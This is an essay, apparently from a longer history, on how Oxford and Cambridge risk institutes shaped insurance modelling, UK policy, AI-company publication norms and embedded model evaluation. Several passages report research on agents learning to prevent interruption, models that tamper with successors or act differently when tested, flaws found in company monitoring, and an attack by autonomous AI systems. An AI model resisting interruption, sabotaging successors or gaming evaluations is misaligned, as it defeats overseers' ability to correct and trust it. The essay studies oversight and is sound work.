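The average loss is the same whether or not the insurers share a model. Sharing one makes it much more likely that no insurer fails in the storm, so a regulator who checked only how often insurers failed would see nothing wrong. But in the bad case, £500m of claims go unpaid and no insurer is left to take over the customers.

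Real models fall somewhere between these extremes. If $\rho$ is the correlation between any two insurers' failures, $p$ the chance that each fails and $n$ the number of insurers, the variance of the number of failures is

$$np(1-p)\,[1+(n-1)\rho]$$

With ten insurers and $p=0.1$, the standard deviation is about 0.9 when the models are independent and 3 when they are identical. A correlation of 0.3 raises it to 1.8. Models from different vendors are unlikely to be independent, because the vendors fit them to the same historical disasters. In software engineering experiments, separate teams writing the same program also tend to make similar mistakes in similar places. So an insurer that switches to a rival's model probably protects the market less than the table suggests.

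Heinrich and colleagues, at Oxford's Institute for New Economic Thinking, later tested the idea in a simulated market of insurers and reinsurers. They compared settings where firms used one, two, three or four risk models. All the models were equally accurate, but each underestimated the danger in a different region. The team ran every setting 400 times, for 4,000 simulated months, with the same catastrophes. Events that bankrupted more than 10% of firms fell from 4,212 with one model to 1,561 with four. As in the ten-insurer example, the total number of bankruptcy events hardly changed. When firms kept thinner safety margins, large events were far more common, at 22,486 with one model and 10,323 with four.

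The simulation supports Amlin's worry, though less strongly than it appears to from the numbers. The team gave each model a different blind spot, so adding models was almost bound to help. Heinrich and colleagues also described their market as entirely hypothetical because they had not fitted it to data from real insurers, and MS Amlin paid for the whole study.

### The scorecard

In November 2015, the Systemic Risk of Modelling Working Party, a group of 30 people from Oxford and the insurance industry, published *Systemic Risk of Modelling in Insurance*. Six members were academics, three worked for Amlin and five worked for companies that sold models. The rest included an actuary from the Bank of England and a director of the rating agency Standard & Poor's. The group's main product was a scorecard that insurers could use to check how much their own practices added to systemic risk.

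The insurer answers ten questions and gives itself a mark from 0, the best, to 5, the worst, on each. It multiplies each mark $m_i$ by a weight $w_i$, adds the results and divides by five:

$$S=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{10}w_i m_i$$

The weights add up to 100, so the worst possible score is also 100.

| Factor | What the insurer estimates | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Data sources | Share of data from reliable, first-hand sources | 7 |
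| Data granularity | Share of data less detailed than the model needs | 9 |
| Model diversity | How evenly its results depend on different models | 14 |
| Model shopping | Share of models chosen for scientific merit and fitness, as opposed to price or approval | 9 |
| Model market | Share of models available from fewer than three suppliers | 11 |
| Autopilot | Share of figures produced too often for anyone to question them | 10 |
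| Asymmetric error checking | Chance that someone checks a decision that looks normal | 7 |
| Control of the modelling process | Share of modelling under documented controls | 5 |
| Risk diversification | How evenly its business is spread over different risks | 14 |
| Market competition | Share of business in markets where prices can fall far below the calculated cost | 14 |

The working party had too few recorded model failures to calculate weights statistically, so it combined a Delphi exercise among experts with an Oxford simulation of the market and a pilot experiment on underwriters' biases.

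For the two questions about spread, it used entropy, a measure of how evenly something divides. If $x_i$ is the share that depends on model $i$, and there are $n$ models, the normalised entropy is

$$H=-\frac{\sum_i x_i\ln x_i}{\ln n}$$

The entropy is 1 when all the models count equally and 0 when only one counts. In one of the working party's examples, a fictional insurer has three models, and the main one is five times as influential as each of the others. The entropy is 0.72, which gives a mark of 3 and adds 8.4 points to the insurer's total score. The total falls from 61.6 to 57.8 in a year. New suppliers enter the insurer's market, which subtracts 4.4 points, but its business becomes concentrated on fewer risks, which adds 2.8.

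The scorecard has a serious gap, given what Amlin had asked. If ten insurers each divide their business evenly among the same three models from three suppliers, all ten get perfect marks for model diversity and model market, even though they share every error in those models. The working party knew about the general problem. It called the scorecard "local" and warned that a system can become more fragile when every firm diversifies in the same way. But a regulator who wanted to know whether the market was safe would have had to compare insurers, and the working party advised against using the scores for that because it expected companies to game the scores as soon as regulators attached consequences to them.

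The publicity described the scorecard less carefully than the working party did. The Oxford Martin School presented it as a way to help firms and regulators measure systemic risk, and Amlin's press release *(Re)insurance Decision-Makers Are Over-reliant, on "Autopilot," Overly Trusting of Models* (2015) advertised a scorecard "quantifying" that risk. The working party wanted a rough indicator that would make people think about their modelling, a more modest and probably more achievable aim.

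It is hard to find any effect on the market or on supervision, although a Bank of England actuary took part. In the Bermuda surveys, the share of firms relying on one vendor rose from 48.5% in 2015 to 59.4% in 2017, and by 2017 no firm used three. These figures cover only one market and two years, but the trend was in the wrong direction. In *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling*, Blier-Wong (2026) warned of a new form of the problem, in which insurers who reuse the same large AI models to read claims, images and sensor data will come to depend on shared predictions and providers.

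Amlin's influence as a funder shows mainly in the choice of subject, as with the corporate clients of the 1960s and 1970s. The working party did ask regulators to tolerate more justified differences between insurers' estimates, which insurers would welcome. But it also criticised underwriters for trusting their models too much and, although its members included model vendors' staff, explained why vendors might put sales before quality.

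Sandberg, a member of the working party, considered the research useful and indirectly linked to FHI's interests, but "not a natural fit". The link was the difficulty of estimating very small probabilities. In 2010 Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Sandberg had pointed out that when experts calculate a tiny chance of disaster, the chance that their calculation is wrong can be much larger. The working party applied this to nuclear power. Reactor designers aimed for about one meltdown in a million years of reactor operation, but three major accidents in roughly 15,000 years of operation suggest a rate closer to 200 in a million.

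The same reasoning applies to estimates of human extinction. Most of what Amlin needed to know, such as how often an underwriting chief should receive a report, was further from FHI's concerns, and FHI eventually handed the research to the Institute for New Economic Thinking. An institute with more money might never have taken on the research.

### Hundreds of proposals for Whitehall

Around 2014, several of the same Oxford researchers took their own ideas to the British government through the Global Priorities Project. FHI ran the project jointly with the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes using evidence to decide how to do the most good. Niel Bowerman, a co-founder of the charity, described the results in a post for it. The post is only one participant's account, but it lists failures in detail, which people seeking credit seldom do.

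In a year the group devised hundreds of policy options, on subjects from poverty and animal suffering to extinction, and held more than a dozen meetings with politicians, party advisers and civil servants. It got these meetings more easily than it had expected. The people it met found many of the ideas interesting but set aside the vast majority without looking into them further.

Proposals were most often ruled out because they weren't politically feasible. Some would have cost the government money, while others would have saved money overall but left some voters worse off, and those voters would have complained. Politicians also had better uses for their time and reputation. Bowerman gives three examples: building more disaster shelters seemed too weird, raising immigration was too unpopular, and special interests could block minimum sizes for pig crates. The proposals with the best chance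 were those that required almost nothing of politicians.

The group studied only two ideas in detail. One was an international panel on the risks of biotechnology, similar to the international process that the 2008 workshop had recommended. It was modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which summarises climate research for governments. Steve Stedman, a former assistant secretary-general of the United Nations, had already spoken to more than fifty experts about such a body. He found no senior scientist willing to champion it and no general belief that it would succeed. He returned the remaining money he had received to set it up.

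The comparison with climate change failed in two ways. First, climate scientists broadly agreed about the problem before their panel existed, while biologists still disagreed about whether anyone should create dangerous new pathogens in a laboratory. Second, warnings about the climate had left climate researchers free to work as before and brought their field more money, whereas biologists who warned about such research would mostly be proposing restrictions on themselves and their colleagues, and their panel would not pay its authors.

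The other idea was an inquiry into "unprecedented technological risk" by the science and technology committee of the Commons or the Lords. The plan was attractive because ministers have to answer such a committee's report in writing. But committees mostly compile what witnesses tell them, and there was very little policy research for witnesses to report. The group would also have needed several sympathetic members, including one willing to spend a great deal of time leading the inquiry.

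Both plans depended on most experts agreeing, and they did not. Bowerman admitted that even FHI's staff disagreed about important parts of what to do. In Haas's terms, the researchers shared a worry and had good access to officials, but had not yet become an epistemic community with a common policy aim.

To explain what had gone wrong, Bowerman adapted a model of policymaking that goes back to the economist Herbert Simon. Bowerman's version separates a response (the outcome people want, such as cutting emissions) from a policy (a way to achieve it, such as tradable permits). At each of the model's middle stages, somebody has to do the analysis and somebody has to build a coalition.

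| Stage | A: analysis | B: coalition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gather information | |
| 2 | Identify the problem | Win agreement that it is a problem |
| 3 | Identify possible responses | Win support for a response |
| 4 | Work out policies | Win support for a policy |
| 5 | Put the policy into effect | |

On this model, the biotechnology panel was an attempt to reach stage 3B when too few people had joined the coalition at stage 2B. The group had wanted the select committee to work out responses and policies (stages 3A and 4A), but Bowerman concluded that committees are more useful at the end, when they can move a policy that already has backers from stage 4B to stage 5. He placed existential risk from AI at stages 1 and 2A, with a little work under way on coalitions and responses. British climate policy was mostly at stages 3B to 5.

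The model explains these failures well but is less reliable as a guide to what to do next. Bowerman allowed that stages could overlap or drop out, that a visible coalition can provoke organised opposition, and that an election or a disaster can suddenly change what is possible. The last point is a large exception, because someone who had followed the stages strictly might still be collecting allies, with no policy ready, when one of Kingdon's policy windows opened.

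In these conversations, officials accepted more readily than Bowerman had expected that new technologies might bring unprecedented risks. They then asked what the government should do and assumed that the researchers would work it out, though Bowerman felt this was the subject on which the group "had the least to say".

Civil servants and politicians in several departments read the group's report on unprecedented technological risks. The government's chief scientific adviser included a chapter by Nick Beckstead and Toby Ord on existential risk in a 2014 annual report. Both are evidence that the subject had become respectable enough to discuss. At the time, the group was closer to being able to offer that than a finished policy. It decided to spend more effort on building support for work on the problem (stage 2B) and looking for responses (stage 3A).

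### Who gets the credit for Finland's report?

In 2017 the Global Priorities Project published *Existential Risk: Diplomacy and Governance* with the backing of Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs. Sebastian Farquhar and five co-authors interviewed experts on pandemics, extreme climate change, nuclear war and other dangers for the report. According to the University of Oxford's *World leaders warned of existential risks in new report*, they launched it at the Finnish Embassy in London with three recommendations.

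The team asked countries to plan together for pandemics, including the worst cases and engineered diseases. They wanted rules for research on geoengineering, such as releasing sulphates high in the atmosphere to cool the planet. They also called on the international community to recognise the value of protecting humanity's future, perhaps in a declaration or through commitments in international law. The proposal for a declaration fits the lessons from Whitehall, though that may not be why the team chose it. Governments give up very little by signing a declaration, and they can do so without agreeing on which risk is greatest.

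Accounts differ on whose report it was. The University of Oxford announced it as the work of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), whose *Archived Papers* lists it under Farquhar's name. Sandberg described a smaller role for FHI, writing that the report came from a workshop that the Global Priorities Project and the Finnish ministry organised and FHI joined. Both descriptions are defensible because FHI was one of the Project's two parent organisations.

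*Existential Risk*, the case study about CSER that the University of Cambridge submitted to the national research assessment, listed "inspiring the Finnish government to commission the report" among the centre's achievements. Its supporting evidence was a testimonial from a professor of international relations at Tampere University in Finland.

The claims are compatible, because one centre can give a ministry an idea and another can carry it out. The staff also overlapped. Haydn Belfield, who had taken part in the British policy talks and co-wrote the report, joined CSER in January 2017. But the evidence for authorship is much stronger than the evidence for inspiration. The report has named authors, and the ministry's support is public. Cambridge supported its claim only with the testimonial from a professor in Tampere, which is weaker evidence than a statement from a ministry official would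 have been.

Each university had a reason to describe only its own part in the Finnish report. Oxford's announcement does not mention CSER. Cambridge's case study does not mention FHI in its entry on the report, although it names FHI as a partner in other work. Adding up the two universities' achievements would therefore count the report twice.

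## Working with AI companies, 2011–2026

FHI got to know the people building AI before they had much of a business. The speakers at its first conference explicitly about AI, in January 2011, included Demis Hassabis, who had just co-founded the London company DeepMind. Sandberg said FHI's turn towards AI began with this conference. Participants received an early manuscript of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's 2014 bestseller. He had begun it in 2009 as a book on existential risk, but the chapter on AI kept growing. FHI hired two technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, in 2011 and 2012.

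Companies could use this research more directly than ministries could, because they employed people who worked on the same problems. In 2016 Armstrong and DeepMind's Laurent Orseau published *Safely Interruptible Agents*, about software that learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. If people interrupt such a system when it is about to do damage, the interruptions may reduce its reward, and it may learn to prevent them. Armstrong and Orseau worked out mathematically when a learning method avoids this problem, and found that one common method already does and another needs only a small change. Their result applied to idealised learners and was far from being a safety rule for a product.

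Bostrom also became an outside adviser to the ethics unit that DeepMind opened in 2017, and institute researchers kept meeting company scientists at events such as the Puerto Rico and Asilomar conferences. Some of these researchers took jobs at the companies. Jan Leike went from FHI to DeepMind, Miles Brundage went to OpenAI in 2018, and Allan Dafoe, who had led FHI's work on AI governance, later joined DeepMind. Each move gave the institutes a well-informed contact inside a company, but it also put a possible critic on the company's payroll and under a duty of confidentiality.

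Belfield argued that AI researchers could influence their employers because they were in short supply. Hassabis had said that they could "vote with their feet". In April 2018, about 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, the company's AI work for the US Defense Department, and in June Google announced that it would not renew the contract. Protests against technology companies' work for immigration agencies had less clear results. Still, an institute might achieve as much by persuading a company's researchers as by persuading its chief executive, at least while the shortage lasted.

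### The Malicious Use report

The best-documented attempt to change how companies behave is *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which FHI, CSER and several partners published in February 2018. It grew out of a two-day workshop in Oxford a year earlier. Brundage, then at FHI, and Shahar Avin of CSER led a group of 26 authors, which included Jack Clark, Dario Amodei and Michael Page from OpenAI. Others came from universities, the security company Endgame, the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security.

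*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) examined how criminals, states and propagandists might use AI over the next few years. It forecast that AI would make existing attacks cheaper, for example by writing a convincing personal message to each victim of a fraud, and would make some new attacks possible. It recommended that policymakers work closely with technical researchers, and that researchers think about misuse before it happened.

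Their advice on publication went against the field's habit of sharing papers and code freely. They suggested that researchers in especially risky areas might assess the dangers before publishing, and then decide how much to release. A laboratory could let people use a model through its own servers without handing over the model itself, or share some results only with trusted organisations. They offered these as options to explore rather than rules.

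According to the University of Cambridge, a House of Lords committee and a US public-private programme led partly by the Department of Homeland Security cited the report. The report also prompted workshops on propaganda and information campaigns, which CSER ran with the Alan Turing Institute and the British defence ministry's science laboratory.

### Did the report delay GPT-2?

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of text for several paragraphs. It published a paper and a small version of the model but held back the full one because the company feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November.

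Cambridge told the national research assessment that OpenAI had delayed publication "in accordance with the CSER recommendation". The report's content and timing fit this claim, as it came out a year before OpenAI's announcement. A more direct link is that Brundage, Clark and Amodei co-wrote both the report and the announcement.

OpenAI's own account did not credit Cambridge with such a role. The announcement quoted the company's charter of April 2018, which had predicted that safety and security concerns would lead the company to publish less. The announcement also pointed to older debates about responsible publication in biotechnology and computer security. The charter appeared two months after the report, so the report could have influenced it. But Clark and Amodei already worked at OpenAI when they helped write the report, and they may just as easily have brought the idea to the workshop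 themselves.

Cambridge's evidence was a testimonial from a programme lead at the Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and non-profits. As with the Finnish report, someone at the organisation that made the decision would have been a better witness. Calling the advice "the CSER recommendation" is also odd, because it came from 26 people, three of them OpenAI staff. The workshop and report probably helped these people develop a position that some of them then applied at OpenAI. CSER deserves part of the credit for that, but nobody has shown that OpenAI would have released the full model at once without the report.

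It is also uncertain whether the delay did any good. Two graduate students built a similar model and released it in August 2019, before OpenAI released its own in full. In November, OpenAI reported it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Supporters could say the delay gave people time to prepare, while critics could say there was little danger to prepare for.

The decision did start an argument about what AI researchers should publish, and CSER staff later worked with the Partnership on AI on guidance for companies. In 2021 the Partnership issued six recommendations, which members could ignore without penalty. It asked researchers to disclose more about the possible effects of their work, research leaders to review risks earlier in a project, and conferences to consider harms when assessing papers.

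Companies could accept this advice more easily than most because secrecy can also serve their commercial interests. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size and training methods, citing both competition and safety. Outsiders could not tell how much each reason mattered.

### A promise to share extreme profits

FHI's *The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and five co-authors, also proposed that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any extremely large profits. The proposal defines "extremely large" relative to world economic output, so the clause would apply only if AI made a company richer than any company has ever been. O'Keefe later worked at OpenAI.

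The payment works like a progressive income tax. Suppose that world output is $100 trillion a year and that a company has signed a clause with the following rates, which are illustrative:

| Annual profit | Share given away | Payment on a profit of $3 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| First $100 billion | 0% | 0 |
| $100 billion to $1 trillion | 1% | $9 billion |
| $1 trillion to $10 trillion | 20% | $400 billion |
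| Total | | $409 billion |

The company gives away about 14% of its profit. If it made $90 billion, it would pay nothing, and at $500 billion it would pay only $4 billion. Each rate applies only to the profit within its band, so earning more never leaves the company with less.

O'Keefe and co-authors thought companies might agree because the promise has a low expected cost when they make it. A board that sees one chance in a thousand of a $3 trillion profit would put that cost at about $0.4 billion, and the company would gain goodwill at once. But the promise seems to get less attractive as AI succeeds, because at one chance in ten the expected cost is $41 billion. A company that did reach such profits could also afford to fight the clause in court, or could move the profits to a subsidiary that had never signed.

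No leading AI company appears to have adopted the clause. The nearest thing was OpenAI's 2019 cap on its first investors' returns, set at 100 times what they put in, with anything above that going to its non-profit parent. OpenAI set the cap before the FHI report came out, so the report can't have caused it. The company dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025.

### From release tests to desks inside the company

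By then companies had a more immediate use for outside researchers in testing their models. At first, evaluators usually received a nearly finished model shortly before its public release. OpenAI said independent outside assessments supplemented its own work, guarded against self-confirmation and helped it decide whether to deploy a model.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing a model just before release may be too late. A company often uses a model internally long before releasing it, and a misaligned model could do serious damage during that time, for instance by tampering with its successor. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model, and testers can't learn about these procedures from the model alone. A model that recognises a test may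 also behave differently in it.

METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates the most capable AI models, gradually came to work more closely with AI companies. In October 2025 it published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. One of METR's staff later spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of AI agents used inside the companies and gave METR access to their most capable internal models. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted.

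A review from May 2026 is unusually good evidence of influence on a company. Anthropic had argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate. The argument relied on a small staff survey with imprecise questions, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR published its original review together with an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, so readers could see the first version, the criticism and the expected changes in order. The changes were to a report, though, which is easier to change than how a company develops its models.

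A policy window opened when details emerged of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo argued that tests on a finished model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. In September, Amodei, now chief executive of Anthropic, promised in an essay to give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. He named METR as an example and compared the arrangement to that of bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's own staff. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar promise on 12 September.

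METR had warned in January 2025 that models could be dangerous before their release, so it had already made the case for earlier access when the incident occurred. The evidence for METR's influence is stronger than the evidence for CSER's influence on GPT-2, although the public alarm probably mattered at least as much.

### What the assessors may see and publish

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work as embedded assessors, meaning outside evaluators with staff-like access inside an AI company. The team has six members, and Anthropic supplies their equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the company can require some redactions but cannot veto what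 METR publishes.

A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo, Transluce (a non-profit research lab) and Goodfire (a company that studies the internal workings of AI models). They work within agreed limits, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe different detailed terms.

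| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and period | Six people, from October 2026 | Six people for four months | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Access | Employee-like, with internal tools | Selected models, training records and pre-approved employees | A handful of models and selected internal evaluations |
| Publication | Its own reports, with no company veto | Two reports | Its own report, but no results on internal-only models |
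| Redaction | Anthropic can require it for some sensitive findings | OpenAI can ask for it, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can ask for it for intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Explaining the limits | May disclose redactions and whether they mattered | May explain how redactions affect its conclusions | Will report which requests for access OpenAI refused |

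METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers misaligned behaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), and METR sets its own priorities within that run. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this looked a lot like contract work. He also relayed a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion but Goodfire had declined.

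Evaluators get their money from several sources. METR relies on donations, though companies give it access and free use of their models. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing costs. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for a separate programme of embedded evaluation. Anthropic said in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Stanciuc pointed out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Accenture was also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic said that pooled or government money would be better, but that neither existed yet.

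OpenAI's arrangements fell short of what Altman had promised. Transluce said its access was not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment existed yet, that assessors could ask to speak to more people, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

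Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. The restriction protects OpenAI from office gossip, but also from accurate employee accounts of things it would prefer to keep quiet.

### What METR found, and what Anthropic removed

METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research is an early test of how such terms work. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR received test scores for unreleased models, internal training measurements and time with researchers. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR did not ask for or receive access to the unreleased models.

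According to Brinsa, Anthropic said in a public report in August that AI was speeding up its research substantially, but by less than a factor of two. METR also read an unpublished version of the report, which was less certain. It put the central estimate just under two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Outsiders with only the public report could not have discovered how close the estimate was to two or how uncertain it was.

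METR itself estimated a slightly different quantity, the rate at which Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks. Most of the team thought the models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the multiple were 1.3 or 3. They attributed roughly 80% of the increase to AI, but this figure was subjective and highly uncertain.

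METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so readers can't check most of the reasoning. The evaluators could still share their main conclusions about risk and describe the important gaps. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. His concern about rivals is reasonable on safety as well as commercial grounds, but a company that wanted to hide an embarrassing result could give the same reason.

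### Can a guest be a critic?

Critics of industry funding worried about company influence long before evaluators worked in Anthropic's offices. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared big technology companies with tobacco companies, which had paid for research to cast doubt on the harm from smoking. They found that, among AI faculty at four leading universities, more than half of those whose funding they could trace had received money from big technology companies. This shows that such funding is common, but establishing whether it changed anyone's conclusions would require comparing similar researchers with and without it.

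*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), by Kevin Wei and three co-authors, draws on interviews with 17 experts about regulatory capture. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting as a way companies influence policy, and ten mentioned academic capture, in which companies use funding and other ties to steer what scholars study and say. These are informed opinions rather than measurements, but they fit the record of the earlier institutes, where clients such as Shell and Amlin influenced the choice of subject more than the answers. Companies can set the agenda without bribing or even disagreeing with anyone, because an evaluator who can study only what a company gives access to will publish on those subjects. Companies can also spend on elections.

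In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued against embedded assessment. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it worked in a research centre that also hosted company staff. An accountant with such ties might have to refuse an audit. Gyges also thought METR was too small for the task, and argued that Anthropic could withdraw METR's access at any time. The comparison with bank supervisors is weak on this last point, because a bank can't remove its supervisors.

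The same closeness causes political problems. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some evaluators had been attacked for their ties to effective altruism, the movement behind the charity that had helped run FHI's Whitehall project. An evaluator will have trouble settling an argument if one side sees it as the companies' friend and the other sees it as an activist.

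Apollo replies that outsiders who keep their distance will miss the most important risks. METR's record partly supports this. It found the vulnerabilities in Anthropic's monitoring, and the gap between the private and public estimates, only because it had inside access. It also criticised Anthropic in public and still got more access afterwards. But METR had agreed with Anthropic's conclusion in that review, and telling a company that a valuable model is too dangerous to use would be a harder test of the relationship.

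Some changes to the terms would answer much of the criticism. A pooled or public fund that also chose the evaluators would leave them less dependent on the company than direct payment does, and Anthropic already accepts the funding part of this. Evaluators should hold no shares in the company, as Anthropic agrees, and should not be large customers of it either. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which make it harder for an evaluator to move straight into a company job. Access for a fixed term that the company can't cut short would help with Gyges's complaint that access can be revoked, although only a law could give evaluators the standing of bank supervisors.

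Redaction is a harder problem, because someone outside the company needs to see the full report and decide whether a deletion protects a secret or the company's reputation. Transluce will send its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but this only partly solves the problem because the committee is still part of OpenAI's own structure. The ban on publishing Transluce's results about internal-only models is probably the worst of the terms, since Apollo's case for embedding assessors rests largely on what can happen before a model is released.

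Even a fully independent evaluator would lack settled methods for judging whether an AI system might escape human control. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argued that talk of "auditing" was premature for this reason, and that the field could not develop safety standards while it relied on opaque judgement. Other researchers need the evidence to find mistakes in METR's reasoning, as METR did in Anthropic's. Companies could publish commercially sensitive details after a delay, when rivals would gain less from them. But if AI is shortening the time between models, evidence that arrives six months late may describe a system the company has already replaced, so a regulator would need to see it immediately.

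## Open letters and the AI summits, 2015–2026

FHI and CSER did most of their work with AI companies in private. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which Jaan Tallinn, the physicist Max Tegmark and three others founded in 2014, used private meetings to prepare public statements. FLI invited researchers and company leaders, looked for wording that nearly all of them could accept, and published it with their names. This let ministers and donors who couldn't judge the arguments themselves see who believed them.

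### The Puerto Rico letter and Musk's money

FLI held its first big conference in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015. According to FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the funding and organisation came from Tallinn, FLI and CSER, and DeepMind's three founders sat on the scientific committee with researchers from Microsoft, Google and several universities. FLI admitted no journalists, and nobody could repeat a talk without the speaker's permission. These rules probably helped, because many AI researchers then found the idea of dangerous superintelligence embarrassing. Participants discussed jobs, law and how soon human-level AI might arrive. Bostrom and Elon Musk spoke in a session on whether AI could rapidly improve itself.

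CRASSH's *The future of artificial intelligence* records that the participants also agreed on research priorities. CRASSH is a humanities centre at Cambridge. An open letter supporting these priorities followed within days. By 11 January, more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed it, including the DeepMind founders, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). The total later passed 8,000. Signing required very little of the signatories. They wanted more research on making AI reliable and beneficial, and did not ask anyone to slow down.

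Musk then promised $10 million for such research. He said that leading researchers thought AI safety was important, and "I agree with them, so I'm today committing $10M" (Kumar 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*). Donors rarely explain a decision so clearly. But Musk had spoken at the conference, already advised CSER, and had been warning about AI in public since 2014. The letter probably affected when he gave and how he explained it more than whether he cared.

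FLI received nearly 300 applications, chose 37 teams and planned to give them about $7 million. Musk's money covered $6 million of this round, but FLI had to spend it in equal parts over three years, so any one-year project it chose would leave later money unused. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation, added $1,186,000. Open Philanthropy thought FLI was very unlikely to have funded the extra projects without its grant, though some would probably have found money elsewhere.

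Open Philanthropy also complained that there were fewer very strong proposals than FLI's estimate had led it to expect. It suspected that small grants had put off some leading institutions, which might explain why few projects dealt with deep learning, the training of large neural networks. This gap proved serious because deep learning produced nearly all the systems that later caused alarm. Still, the grants paid mainstream academics to work on a subject they might otherwise have avoided, and supported a joint Oxford–Cambridge centre on AI policy.

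### The campaign against autonomous weapons

Six months later, on 28 July 2015, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and the Australian computer scientist Toby Walsh announced another open letter at a conference in Buenos Aires. In it, AI researchers made a specific request to governments about weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. FLI had helped to organise the letter (Tegmark, 2015, *Open letter on AI weapons*).

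The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) argued that autonomous weapons would be feasible within years. It warned that because these weapons, unlike nuclear weapons, need no rare materials, other countries would follow once one military power built them, and terrorists and dictators would soon be able to buy them. The letter acknowledged the argument that machines could spare soldiers' lives, but warned that this could make wars easier to start. Its signatories also feared that a public backlash against AI in general would harm their field. They called for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control".

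According to a copy of the open letter from the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2015), it had 20,171 signatures, and 2,981 of them (about 15%) came from AI and robotics researchers. Only the researchers' signatures are evidence of what experts thought, although the total is impressive for a petition.

Governments had been discussing these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2014, so the letter can't have started the UN talks. The campaign group Article 36 had been promoting the phrase "meaningful human control" since 2013. Communications of the ACM (2015), a computing magazine, reported that Walsh hoped to "help move the UN talks along". In December 2016 the convention's members set up a formal group of government experts. The letter gave campaigners useful scientific support, but they had already been asking for stronger talks.

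Ten years later they still had no treaty. In September 2026 FLI, six governments, the Red Cross and others sponsored a forum in New York, where ministers and UN officials called for negotiations to begin in November. At the November conference in Geneva, the convention's 128 members gave the expert group two more years to draft an instrument and put off deciding whether it would be binding. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from the United States, which preferred voluntary norms, and Russia, which thought existing law was enough. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding agreement. The convention works by consensus, so winning over more states would not have changed the result unless they included the opponents.

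### Principles that nine in ten could accept

In January 2017 FLI held a second conference, this time at Asilomar in California, where biologists had agreed on limits for genetic engineering research in 1975. FLI kept the 23 proposed AI principles that at least 90% of participants supported. Participants agreed, for example, that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, and that countries should avoid an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons. They did not specify who would enforce these principles.

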